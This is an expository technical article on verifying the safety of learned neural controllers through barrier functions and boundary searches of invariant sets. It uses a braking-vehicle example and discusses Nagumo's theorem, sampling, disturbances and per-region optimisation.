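# Verifying a learned controller's safety by searching the boundary of an invariant set

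## The controlled system, the safe region and the learned barrier function

A controller is a rule that turns a machine's current state into a command, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers traditionally derived these rules from equations of motion, but many now train a neural network instead. The network often works well in trials, but that doesn't prove the machine will never hit anything. Safety verification tries to prove this for a mathematical model of the machine.

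A common method for verifying safety uses a set of states that the machine never leaves once inside and that contains no dangerous states. A barrier function describes this set by being nonnegative inside it and negative outside. When the barrier function is a neural network, nobody can check these two properties by reading the formula, so verification becomes a search for points where one of them fails. This search can be limited to the set's boundary.

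### State, control and dynamics

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that fix its condition at one instant. The control u is the list of numbers that the controller may choose at that instant, and the limits of motors and brakes confine it to a permitted set U. The dynamics give the rate at which the state changes:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the drift, or how the state would move with no control, and g(x) sets how strongly each control affects each part of the state. At any fixed state, the rate of change is a constant plus a linear function of u, so the system is called control-affine. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) poses the verification problem for such systems, with f and g known and U defined by linear inequalities.

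The example system is a small vehicle on a straight track that ends at a wall. Its state consists of its position x₁ (in m) and velocity x₂ (in m/s), and its control is the acceleration u (in m/s²). The dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, so f(x) = (x₂, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). The motor and brakes can produce an acceleration of at most 1 m/s² in either direction, so |u| ≤ 1. The top speed is 2 m/s, so |x₂| ≤ 2. The wall is at x₁ = 1.

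Control theorists call this system the double integrator because integrating the control twice over time gives the position. It is a standard first test for safety methods. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the motivating example, and *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses it with the same limit on u. The system is especially useful because one can work out the right answer with school physics and check a learned answer against it.

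### The safe region and the set that stays inside it

The safe region C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} is the set of states that the designer permits, where h is a given function. For the vehicle, h(x) = 1 − x₁ is the distance left to the wall, so C contains every state with x₁ ≤ 1, whatever the speed.

Being in C is a weak form of safety because a collision may already be unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but it cannot brake in time. The small vehicle has states like this too. At x = (0.5, 2), it is half a metre from the wall, but stopping from speed x₂ under full braking takes x₂²/2 metres, which is 2 metres here. It reaches the wall at about 1.7 metres per second even if it brakes fully the whole way.

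So the designer needs a second, smaller set. A barrier function b defines the candidate set D = {x : b(x) ≥ 0}. The designer must prove that D lies wholly inside C and that D is forward-invariant (some papers write "positive invariant"), which means that no trajectory that starts in D ever leaves it. In symbols, x(0) ∈ D implies x(t) ∈ D for all t ≥ 0. If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in D stays in C for all time, and the designer can establish this without computing any trajectories.

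Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of the system together with its controller. A policy μ is a function that assigns a permitted control to each state, and a set may be forward-invariant under one policy but not under another. When no policy has been chosen, the claim about D is that at least one policy with values in U makes it forward-invariant.

For the vehicle, the obvious choice b = h fails under every policy. At the wall with any forward speed, the next instant lies beyond it, and the rate of change of h is −x₂, which does not contain u at all. Chen and colleagues give the standard repair, which subtracts the stopping distance. With the numbers of the example it reads

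b*(x) = 1 − x₁ − max(0, x₂)²/2.

At two metres per second, b* ≥ 0 requires the vehicle to be at or behind x₁ = −1, two metres short of the wall. This set is forward-invariant under the policy that brakes fully whenever x₂ > 0 and otherwise applies no control. It is not forward-invariant under a policy that never brakes, because a vehicle starting at (−1, 2) coasts into the wall after one second. No forward-invariant subset of C can be larger, because from any state in C outside the stopping-distance curve the vehicle hits the wall even under full braking. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) derives the same parabola for a mirror-image wall and identifies the region it bounds as the "viability kernel", viability theory's term for the largest subset of C in which some control can keep the system forever.

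Terminology and notation vary across the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call C the constraint set and use "safe set" only for the smaller set. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) refer to an allowable set and use h for the barrier function. Some papers also use the opposite sign, so that negative values mark the inside.

### What training produces, and why test runs fall short

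For most machines nobody can write down a formula like b*, so the barrier function has to be learned. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, distinguish three cases by what is learned. In the first, the policy already exists and a network learns only a barrier function for it. In the second, a network learns only the barrier function, and at run time a program called a safety filter uses it to determine the controls, passing on only those that respect b. In the third, two networks learn together, one for the policy and one for the barrier function.

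The choice affects what a verifier has to check. With a fixed policy, D must be forward-invariant under that policy. With a barrier function alone, each state needs only some permitted control that keeps the system in D. The second condition is weaker, and Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a barrier function against one particular policy can lead a verifier to reject a valid function. For example, a verifier that checked b* against the coasting policy would wrongly reject the set b* ≥ 0.

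Running the controller many times can show that it is unsafe, since one crash is enough, but cannot prove that it is safe. Suppose a policy brakes fully once the wall is half a metre away, and stopping from one metre per second takes exactly that distance. A thousand test runs that reach this point at one metre per second or less will all avoid a crash, but a run that reaches it at 1.1 metres per second needs about 0.6 metres to stop and will hit the wall. Finitely many tests always leave some starting states untested, because the states form a continuum, and a neural network may behave oddly in a region too small for the tests to hit. A ten-second run with no collision is also evidence about only those ten seconds, whereas the safety claim covers all time.

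A low training error has the same weakness, because the conditions on a barrier function must hold at every state but training can only penalise violations at sampled states. Dawson and colleagues say that zero error on the samples is only statistical evidence that the function is valid. In one of their examples, a spacecraft must stay within a certain range of another, and training uses 100,000 samples of a six-dimensional state. A regular grid with that many points would have fewer than seven along each axis. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds an exact verifier to the training loop because counterexamples may lie outside the training data.

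A verifier still proves a statement about the model. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine departs significantly from the equations. For the vehicle, a wet track that halved the braking force would double the stopping distance and invalidate b*.

### From barrier certificates to neural barrier functions

Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics of barrier functions to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the condition on a set's boundary that determines whether the set is forward invariant, a result that others rediscovered several times. The word "barrier" came later, from optimisation, where a barrier function is a penalty that keeps a solver out of undesirable regions. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a way to prove the safety of hybrid systems, which combine continuous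 motion with sudden switches. Their proof uses a function of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe region from all trajectories that start in a given initial set. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* explains that the method is attractive in practice because it does not require computing the set of states that the trajectories reach, which is usually the most computationally demanding step.

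A barrier certificate in this sense concerns a system whose behaviour is already settled. Control barrier functions brought in the choice of u. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) compares the step to one that Sontag had taken for Lyapunov functions, energy-like functions that prove that a system settles at a resting point: he turned them from a tool for analysing a given controller into a tool for building one. An early control version required that at each state some control keep b from falling. Ames and colleagues consider this stronger than necessary, and the version now in use requires only that some u in U satisfy

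ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where ḃ is the rate of change of b along the motion and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(b) = b, for instance, a state where b = 0.5 may lose b at a rate of up to 0.5 per second, and a state where b = 0.1 at a rate of up to 0.1. Deep inside D the system moves almost freely, and on the boundary, where b = 0, the function must not fall at all.

The remaining problem was how to find b. For systems with polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial barrier function by writing the expressions that must be nonnegative as sums of squares. Dawson and colleagues note that this method is limited to polynomial systems and scales poorly with the number of state variables. Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions. The first proposals to use them, from 1994 onwards, concerned Lyapunov functions and small systems,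 and the idea received little attention until 2018. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together, and others soon trained policies together with barrier functions.

### ReLU networks as affine pieces

A neuron in a ReLU network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The simplest one of use for the braking vehicle is max(0, x₂). For negative x₂ the neuron is inactive and outputs 0; for positive x₂ it is active and outputs x₂. Both are affine functions, that is, a constant plus fixed multiples of the inputs, and they meet in a kink at x₂ = 0. Put the neuron into a barrier function,

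b(x) = 1 − x₁ − k·max(0, x₂),

where training chooses the weight k. The plane of states falls into two halves. Where x₂ ≤ 0, b(x) = 1 − x₁, and where x₂ ≥ 0, b(x) = 1 − x₁ − k·x₂. With k = 1, D contains the states where the distance to the wall in metres is at least the forward speed in metres per second. Its boundary follows the wall, x₁ = 1, for all reversing speeds, turns a corner at (1, 0), and then slants in a straight line to (−1, 2).

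Larger networks work the same way with more pieces. Fix a pattern S, the list of neurons that are active. Every neuron's input is then an affine function of x, so the requirement that it be nonnegative (or, for an inactive neuron, nonpositive) is one linear inequality. The states that satisfy all these inequalities form a polyhedron, the activation region of S, and on it the whole network reduces to

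b(x) = W̄(S)ᵀx + r̄(S)

with a fixed slope vector W̄(S) and a fixed constant r̄(S). In the example the slope is (−1, −k) where the neuron is active and (−1, 0) where it is inactive, and the constant is 1 in both. Some patterns belong to no state at all. If a second neuron computes max(0, x₂ − 1), there are four on/off patterns but only three regions, because no speed exceeds 1 while being negative.

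Activation regions meet along hinges, such as the line x₂ = 0, where b is continuous but its slope may jump. Most of the theory assumes that b has a derivative everywhere, so Dawson and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions for continuous-time systems. Zhang and colleagues accept the jumps and use ReLU networks, which train quickly, are common in safe control, and have affine pieces that allow an exact check one piece at a time.

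### Answering a yes-or-no question by minimisation

Both parts of the claim about D require some quantity to be nonnegative at every point of some set. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, observe that many specifications in control reduce to the sign of one expression over a domain. Constrained minimisation can decide whether such a requirement holds. It looks for the smallest value, or optimum, of an objective function F among the points that meet certain conditions, called constraints. If the optimum is zero or more, F is nonnegative everywhere on the set. If it is negative, the point that attains it is a counterexample that anyone can check by substitution.

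A vehicle whose speed x₂ lies between −1 and 2 needs x₂²/2 metres to stop in either direction. To check whether it can always stop within 1.5 metres, we minimise F = 1.5 − x₂²/2 subject to −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. The minimum is −0.5, at x₂ = 2, so the vehicle cannot always stop within that distance, and top speed is the counterexample. A solver that starts at x₂ = −0.5 and moves step by step wherever F decreases will reach x₂ = −1, where F = 1, and stop there, missing the counterexample. Li and colleagues describe this as the usual outcome of gradient descent, which is fast but typically finds only a local minimum. Their own solver also computes a certified lower bound, a number that F provably does not fall below anywhere in the domain.

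## Why safety reduces to two searches over a boundary

A verifier needs a defined set of states to search before it can minimise anything. The claim about D is that it lies inside the safe region C and is forward invariant. Together, these two properties keep every trajectory that starts in D inside C.

Containment, the claim that every state in D is safe, can be checked by searching the boundary unless D has an unsafe region that lies entirely in its interior. Forward invariance is a claim about infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time. It can also be checked on the boundary, but only under several assumptions about the system, each of which can fail in practice.

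### A trajectory can leave only through the boundary

Suppose a trajectory starts in D and is outside D at some later time. Let τ be the last moment up to which it has stayed in D. Because b is continuous, D includes its boundary, so x(τ) is still in D. But the trajectory is outside D at times arbitrarily soon after τ, so some states outside D are arbitrarily close to x(τ), and x(τ) is therefore on the boundary. Every escape thus starts on the boundary, and checking the velocities there is enough to rule out escapes.

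The tangent cone T_D(x) collects the harmless velocities. It consists of the directions in which one can start to move from x without leaving D to first order. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) uses the standard definition, due to Bouligand, which rests on the distance from a point to the set:

v ∈ T_D(x) exactly when lim inf dist(x + sv, D)/s = 0 as s falls to 0.

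A direction v is in the cone if, after a small step of length s along v, the distance outside D divided by s shrinks to zero as s does. Suppose D is a disc of radius 1 and the step starts on its edge. If v is tangent to the edge, a step of 0.01 ends about 0.00005 outside D, and the ratio shrinks to zero with the step. If v points outwards at 45 degrees, the ratio stays near 0.7 however small the step, so v is not in the cone. At an interior state every direction is in the cone, so the cone matters only on the boundary, as *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) points out.

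Nagumo's theorem (1942) applies to a system ẋ = F(x) with exactly one trajectory from each starting state. It states that a closed set D is forward-invariant if and only if F(x) lies in the tangent cone T_D(x) at every boundary state x. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the theorem in this form and, for a smooth b, reduces the condition to ∇b(x)·F(x) ≥ 0 wherever b(x) = 0. The gradient ∇b is the vector of b's slopes and points into D. When the control has not yet been chosen, Zhang and colleagues, in *SEEV*, use a version that requires only that some u in U satisfy f(x) + g(x)u ∈ T_D(x) at each boundary state. An invariance counterexample is a boundary state with no such u.

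On the part of the boundary of the set b* ≥ 0 where the braking vehicle has x₂ > 0, the gradient of b* is (−1, −x₂) and the state's velocity is (x₂, u), so their dot product is −x₂(1 + u). With |u| ≤ 1, this is nonnegative only for u = −1. Full braking therefore moves the state along the boundary, and any other control takes it out of D. Where the vehicle reverses away from the wall, the gradient is (−1, 0) and the dot product is −x₂, which is positive for every control.

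The condition has to hold at every boundary state, because passing it at one state does not prove that the vehicle is safe from that state. If the vehicle is at rest at the wall, at (1, 0), the product is zero for every u, so even full acceleration towards the wall passes. A policy that accelerates there and at nearby states drives into the wall, but it fails the condition at the neighbouring boundary states with x₂ > 0, where only full braking passes.

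The gradient form of the condition can correctly replace the tangent cone only if ∇b is also nonzero at every boundary state. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, give the example b(x) = x³ with ẋ = −1. The set is x ≥ 0 and its only boundary state is 0, where the slope of x³ is zero. The product of ∇b and ẋ is therefore zero and the state passes, although every trajectory moves left and out of the set. Nagumo's theorem correctly rules this state out, since the tangent cone at 0 contains no direction to the left.

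The barrier condition ḃ ≥ −α(b) applies throughout D and includes Nagumo's condition as the case b = 0. Konda and colleagues prove a partial converse for a system with a fixed policy. If D is invariant, and b is twice differentiable with bounded level sets and a nonzero gradient on the boundary, then some function in place of α satisfies the inequality everywhere. But a safety filter usually uses an α that the designer chose in advance, which may be too strict at some interior states. The boundary check then proves that D can be kept invariant, but not that this filter can always find a control.

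### Being inside C and pointing into D

The two parts of the claim about D are easy to confuse because both contain an inclusion. Containment, D ⊆ C, relates two sets of states. Nagumo's condition, f(x) + g(x)u ∈ T_D(x), relates a velocity to a set of directions and does not involve C.

A one-dimensional system shows that containment doesn't give invariance. Let ẋ = 1, D = [0, 1] and C = [−1, 2]. All of D is in C, so a search for unsafe states on the boundary of D, which consists of 0 and 1, finds nothing. But the tangent cone to D at 1 contains only the directions v ≤ 0, and the velocity there is 1. Every trajectory that starts at a state x₀ in D leaves D after 1 − x₀ seconds and becomes unsafe when it leaves C after 2 − x₀ seconds.

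Even unlimited control cannot always keep the state in a given set. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, and u can be any number. C is the disc of radius 3, and D is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, which lies inside it. At the top of the diamond, (0, 1), x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the control, because u directly affects only x₁. The state therefore leaves D, and it can't stay in C either. While it is in the disc with x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ is at most √8, or about 2.8, so x₂ grows by more than 2 per second and the state leaves the disc within a second.

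Invariance doesn't imply containment either. With ẋ = −x, D = [−3, 3] and the same C = [−1, 2], the velocities at both ends of D point inwards, so D is forward-invariant. But a system that starts at 3 is already outside C and therefore unsafe. So the verifier has to run both searches, because a pass on one is no evidence about the other.

### Discrete time

The argument so far depends on the trajectory being continuous. Many controllers and simulators use a discrete-time model x_{k+1} = F(x_k), in which the state jumps from one value to the next and can cross the boundary without landing on it. As *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) notes, Nagumo's theorem does not extend to such systems.

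The map F(x) = 2(1 − x²) on D = [−1, 1] passes a boundary check because it sends both boundary states to 0, the centre of D. But it sends every state with |x| below about 0.71 outside D in one step. For example, 0 goes to 2.

In discrete time, invariance requires F(x) ∈ D for every x in D, both on the boundary and in the interior. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines invariance this way for systems with random disturbances, where it must also hold for every possible disturbance. The search covers more states than in continuous time, but each check is simpler because it needs only the value b(F(x)). According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), the continuous-time condition involves a derivative, so a verifier that works with bounds has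 to bound the network's gradient as well as its output.

For some maps, checking the boundary is still enough. If F is linear and D is a bounded convex polyhedron, checking only the corners is enough, because every state in D is a weighted average of corners and F preserves weighted averages. Checking the boundary can fail when F is nonlinear. In the example above, F maps [−1, 1] to [0, 2]. It rises until x = 0 and then falls, so its maximum value, 2, comes from an interior state.

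A homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous, takes boundaries to boundaries. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to check whether a network sends every input in a given set to a safe output. If the input set and the safe set are both D, this amounts to checking whether D is invariant. Suppose that D is bounded and F is a homeomorphism that sends the boundary of D into D, but sends some interior state to a point y outside D. If D encloses no hole, a path leads from y out to infinity without touching D. But F(D) is bounded, so the path must cross the boundary of F(D), which consists of images of boundary states and therefore lies in D. This is a contradiction, so no such y exists.

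Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and any loop in it can shrink to a point within it. This rules out holes in the plane, but in three or more dimensions the set must also enclose no cavity. For example, the three-dimensional shell between radii 1 and 2 is simply connected, because a loop can slide around the cavity. The identity map sends a sphere of radius 1.5 into this shell, but it sends the sphere's centre into the cavity.

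Searching the boundary can greatly reduce the number of pieces to check. Liang and colleagues test a network with two inputs, two outputs and five hidden neurons, using the unit square as the input set. Proving safety takes 10,000 cells when they divide up the whole square and 400 pieces when they divide up only its four sides. A different network, with seven hidden neurons, folds its input square, so some interior inputs map to the edge of the output set. They divide this square into 40,000 cells and exclude the 31,473 on which the determinant of the network's derivative matrix is never zero, which rules out a fold. After adding back the excluded cells that touch the edge of the square, they have 9,071 left to check.

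One-to-one maps need as many outputs as inputs. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the one-to-one requirement to open maps, which send interior points to interior points but may send several input points to the same output point. A network is an open map if no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU meet the activation condition, but ordinary ReLU does not because it is flat for negative inputs.

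A small enough time step also makes the boundary check valid. If a model advances by x_{k+1} = x_k + T·F(x_k), and the values of F at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between those states, the step is a homeomorphism whenever TL < 1. Invertible residual networks, one of the families that Liang and colleagues list, are invertible for the same reason.

### Controls held between samples

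A real controller often falls between the two kinds of model, because the machine moves continuously but a computer reads its state only every T seconds and holds the command constant in between. Even if the controller meets the condition at the boundary, the state can cross the boundary between samples, before the controller reacts. Suppose the vehicle coasts inside D, brakes fully once b* ≤ 0, and samples every 0.1 seconds. At one metre per second and 0.51 metres from the wall, b* is 0.01 and the vehicle coasts. At the next sample it is 0.41 metres away and needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.4 metres per second.

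Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, repair this by demanding more at each sample than the barrier condition does. They write the safe set with the opposite sign, but in the notation used here the condition is

ḃ(x_k, u_k) ≥ −α(b(x_k)) + ν.

The controller margin ν must be large enough to cover whatever can go wrong before the next sample. With this margin, the condition forces b to rise in a strip along the boundary, so the vehicle may never be able to use that strip. The physical margin is the size of the strip. The table gives three versions of the controller margin, with values for the vehicle computed from b*, T = 0.1 s and α(b) = 10b. Δ bounds how fast the state can move, l₁ bounds how much the terms of the condition change per unit of distance, l₂ is the same bound without the α term, and η bounds how fast ḃ can fall.

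| Controller margin ν | Value for the vehicle | Width of the strip, in terms of b* |
|---|---|---|
| (l₁Δ/l₂)(e^{l₂T} − 1), from earlier work | 6.0 m/s | 0.60 m |
| l₁TΔ | 5.4 m/s | 0.54 m |
| ½Tη | 0.1 m/s | 0.01 m |

Breeden and colleagues prove that the ½Tη margin is at most half the l₁TΔ margin, and for the vehicle it is far less than half. The difference determines whether the method is usable, because a vehicle that must stay an extra 60 centimetres from every obstacle cannot get through a doorway. In their simulations of a wheeled robot among obstacles and of a turning spacecraft, the new margins let the system complete tasks at which the older method failed.

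b* cannot meet the condition with even the smallest margin. On the forward part of its boundary, the highest ḃ any permitted control can achieve is 0, under full braking, so no permitted control meets the condition within the last centimetre. The largest invariant set leaves no braking in reserve, so a sampled controller needs a smaller set.

There are other ways to account for sampling. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares b at the end of the held period with b at its start. This comparison alone would miss a dip in b between those times, so the condition includes a margin of at least T times a bound on b's gradient times a bound on the speed of the state. For the vehicle, this comes to 0.5 metres. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations. For any d > 0, the slightly larger set b ≥ −d is forward-invariant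 if the error from holding the control is small enough, and frequent sampling keeps that error small. The containment search must then show that this larger set lies in C.

### Unique trajectories

Nagumo's theorem assumes that each state has exactly one trajectory starting from it. Consider ẋ = √|x| and the set x ≤ 0. At the boundary state 0, the velocity is 0, which is in the tangent cone, so the check passes. One trajectory from 0 stays there forever. But x(t) = t²/4 also satisfies the equation, since its rate of change t/2 equals √(t²/4), and it leaves the set immediately. A trajectory that starts inside the set can also leave, since one that starts at −1 reaches 0 after two seconds and can then follow the same path out.

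Konda and colleagues call a set weakly positive invariant if at least one trajectory from each of its states stays inside, and positively invariant if every trajectory does. Here the boundary condition proves only the weak property. That is not enough for safety, because nobody chooses which trajectory the machine follows, and some may leave the set.

The usual fix is to require the velocity to be Lipschitz, meaning that between any two nearby states it changes by at most a fixed multiple of their distance. The function √|x| violates this because its slope grows without limit near 0. A ReLU policy network is Lipschitz because it consists of finitely many affine pieces that join continuously, so its trajectories are unique if f and g are also Lipschitz. A policy that switches abruptly, such as one that brakes fully from the instant x₂ becomes positive, is not Lipschitz, and its trajectories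 need a separate argument. The same problem arises when there is a barrier function but no policy, because Nagumo's condition gives a suitable control at each boundary state separately, and these controls must still be combined into a policy with unique trajectories. The barrier theorem that Breeden and colleagues start from explicitly covers only Lipschitz policies.

Konda and colleagues offer a condition that works without uniqueness. It requires ḃ ≥ −μ(b) throughout an open region containing D, where μ is a continuous function such that no solution of ẇ = −μ(w) starting at w = 0 ever becomes negative. In the example, b(x) = −x, so ḃ = −√|b|, and μ(b) would have to be at least √|b|. But ẇ = −√|w| has the solution w = −t²/4, which starts at 0 and becomes negative, so the condition correctly rejects the set. It also rejects the earlier example with x³. However, the verifier has to check states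 away from the boundary, including some outside D, so it loses the reduction that made the search small.

A trajectory can also end in finite time. With ẋ = x², a trajectory that starts at x = 1 never leaves the set x ≥ 0, but it goes to infinity in one second, so a claim about all later time has no meaning for it. If D is bounded, this cannot happen to a trajectory that stays in D.

### Errors in the model

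So far the equations have been exact. Suppose instead that the true dynamics are ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w, where the disturbance w is unknown but never larger than δ. The rate of change of b gains the term ∇b·w. In the worst case w points straight out of D and this term equals −δ‖∇b‖, where ‖∇b‖ is the length of the gradient. The boundary condition therefore becomes

max over u in U of ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ δ‖∇b(x)‖.

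This is the gradient form of the theorem that *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* uses for systems with disturbances. The theorem requires the velocity to lie in the tangent cone for every possible disturbance.

The set b* ≥ 0 fails this condition for every δ above zero, since the best achievable value on its forward boundary is exactly zero. That is the right answer. A vehicle that needs all of its remaining distance to stop will hit the wall if anything pushes it forward. For δ = 0.1, the barrier function

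b(x) = 1 − x₁ − 2.25·max(0, x₂ + 0.1)

passes. Where x₂ > −0.1, the gradient is (−1, −2.25), with length about 2.46, so the condition requires about 0.246. Full braking achieves 2.25 − x₂, which is at least 0.25 up to the top speed of 2. Where x₂ < −0.1, the gradient has length 1 and the vehicle is reversing at more than 0.1 metres per second, which is enough whatever the control. At the kink between the two pieces, full braking meets both requirements. The set lies inside C, but it is much smaller than before. At top speed the vehicle has to keep 4.7 metres from the wall instead of 2, and it may not stand still closer than about 23 centimetres. A more careful shape would waste less space, but any set that passes has to give some up.

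If the disturbance bound δ is unknown, the verifier can compute it by dividing the best achievable value of ∇b·(f + gu) by ‖∇b‖ and minimising the result over the boundary. A positive minimum is the size of the largest disturbance under which the condition still holds. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) covers disturbances of unspecified size. It replaces the tangent cone with a stricter one that excludes borderline directions, and proves that velocities in this cone correspond to a strict kind of invariance that survives small added perturbations.

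### The edge of the examined region

A computer search covers a bounded region. The verifier of Li and colleagues, for example, works on a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. If b is positive somewhere on the edge of the box, D extends beyond the box, and a trajectory can leave there without passing through a state with b = 0. The verifier does not check what happens outside the box, and a neural network's values may be meaningless where it had no training data.

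One repair is to cut D off at the edge of the examined region and apply Nagumo's condition along the cut too. For the vehicle, the examined speeds are |x₂| ≤ 2. The speed must not rise at x₂ = 2, which requires u ≤ 0, and must not fall at x₂ = −2, which requires u ≥ 0. The permitted range of u allows both. At the corner (−1, 2), where the cut meets the boundary of b*, the vehicle must brake fully, which also satisfies u ≤ 0. At the corner (1, −2), b* allows any control, so u ≥ 0 is enough. The set therefore satisfies Nagumo's condition along the speed limits.

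This check can fail when everything else passes. If the track slopes so that gravity accelerates the vehicle away from the wall at 1.5 m/s², braking before the wall becomes easier, and the states with b* = 0 pass by a wide margin. But at x₂ = −2, even full forward acceleration leaves a net acceleration of 0.5 m/s² in reverse, so the vehicle leaves the speed range and enters states the verifier never checked.

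Position also needs a limit, and the cut fails there even on level ground. If the box ends at x₁ = −10, a vehicle reversing across that line leaves the box whatever its control, because u changes the speed and not the position directly. As at the wall, D must leave the reversing vehicle room to stop, which adds the requirement x₁ + 10 ≥ min(0, x₂)²/2. When b is a neural network, a designer can avoid separate conditions along the edge of the box by training b to be negative on all of it. The only extra check is then that b is negative on every face. D can still have parts outside the box, but a trajectory that starts in the part inside must cross b = 0 before it reaches the edge.

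## Searching for boundary states outside the safe region

A single unsafe state in D refutes containment. The boundary search looks for one by solving this problem:

minimise h(x) subject to b(x) = 0.

Every state with b(x) = 0 belongs to D. If h(x) < 0 as well, the state lies outside C and is a counterexample to containment. One counterexample is enough, so the solver doesn't have to find the lowest value of h.

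The search does not involve the dynamics or the permitted controls, so its result still holds if an engineer later fits weaker brakes. For the same reason, it takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues' *SEEV* runs it before any check that involves the dynamics.

### A first barrier function for the braking vehicle

Suppose the designer wants the vehicle's distance to the wall in metres to be at least its speed in metres per second, and writes

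b(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

This rule is sensible for forward speeds, since the stopping distance x₂²/2 is at most x₂ up to the top speed of 2. On the boundary, h(x) = 1 − x₁ = x₂, so h is smallest at the lowest permitted speed. Its minimum is −2, at the state (3, −2).

At (3, −2), the vehicle is two metres beyond the wall and reversing at top speed. The formula subtracts the speed, so a negative speed raises b, and reversing at 2 m/s offsets two metres of position. Test runs that start in front of the wall and stay in D would never expose the mistake, because the vehicle would need a forward speed at x₁ = 1 to pass the wall, and b is negative in any such state. But the claim covers every state in D, and a designer who accepts any starting state with b ≥ 0 would accept (3, −2).

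Counting only forward speed fixes the problem, as in the earlier ReLU example b(x) = 1 − x₁ − max(0, x₂). On its boundary, h is 0 for reversing speeds and x₂ for forward speeds. The minimum of h is 0, which passes because C includes the states with h = 0. This check does not show whether the brakes can keep the vehicle in the set.

The appendix to the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the correct minimisation problem for this search but swaps the labels for its result, calling a nonnegative optimum unsafe and a negative one safe. A nonnegative optimum is the safe outcome, so under the swapped labels the vehicle two metres beyond the wall would count as proof of safety. The swap seems to be a typo, since the paper's lemma requires that no boundary state have h(x) < 0, and the next problem in the same appendix has the labels in the right order.

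### One activation region at a time

When b is a ReLU network, the condition b(x) = 0 describes a bent surface made of flat pieces. Solvers handle one flat piece much more easily than the whole surface, so Zhang and colleagues, in *SEEV*, split the problem by activation region. Write X̄(S) for the polyhedron of states on which the pattern S of neurons is active. For each such region that meets the boundary, the verifier solves

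minimise h(x) subject to W̄(S)ᵀx + r̄(S) = 0 and x ∈ X̄(S).

The lowest of the results is the minimum over the whole boundary, provided the verifier has listed every region that meets it.

The repaired braking function has two regions, and the search minimises 1 − x₁ in each. Where x₂ ≤ 0, the constraint is 1 − x₁ = 0 and the minimum is 0. Where x₂ ≥ 0, the constraint is 1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0 and the minimum is again 0, at (1, 0). This state lies where the regions meet, so it belongs to both problems. It needs no special treatment because the search uses only the value of h at a state, not the slope of b.

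The difficulty of each problem depends on h. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If h is convex, the problem is to minimise a convex function over a polyhedron, so any local minimum is global and standard solvers find it quickly. If h is affine, as for the wall, the problem is a linear program, which is easier still.

A convex h also means that the unsafe region, where h < 0, is convex, so the easy case is a machine that must avoid a single convex obstacle. All four test systems in *SEEV* are of this kind. In one, a drone must avoid a tree trunk of radius 0.2, so h(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.04. In another, a spacecraft must stay at least 0.25 units from its target.

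The hard case is a machine that must stay inside a round region, such as the disc of radius 3 with h(x) = 9 − ‖x‖². The solver must find the point of each flat piece that is farthest from the centre. On a bounded piece, that point is always at a corner, but a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, and a solver that only moves downhill may stop at the wrong one. For an h that is not convex, Zhang and colleagues recommend dReal, a program that decides whether any state satisfies a list of equations and inequalities, up to a chosen numerical tolerance. They say it does this in a tractable time. But all their test systems have a convex h, so their experiments give little evidence about the hard case.

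### An obstacle in the middle of D

A nonnegative minimum proves that no boundary state is unsafe, but D also has an interior. Take the tree trunk again, with the drone's heading left out so that the state is just its position in the plane, and let the barrier function be

b(x) = 4 − ‖x‖².

D is the disc of radius 2 around the trunk. On its boundary, ‖x‖² = 4, so h(x) = 4 − 0.04 = 3.96 everywhere. Every boundary state is safe by a wide margin, so the search finds no violation, even though the whole trunk lies inside D. At the trunk's centre, b = 4 and h = −0.04.

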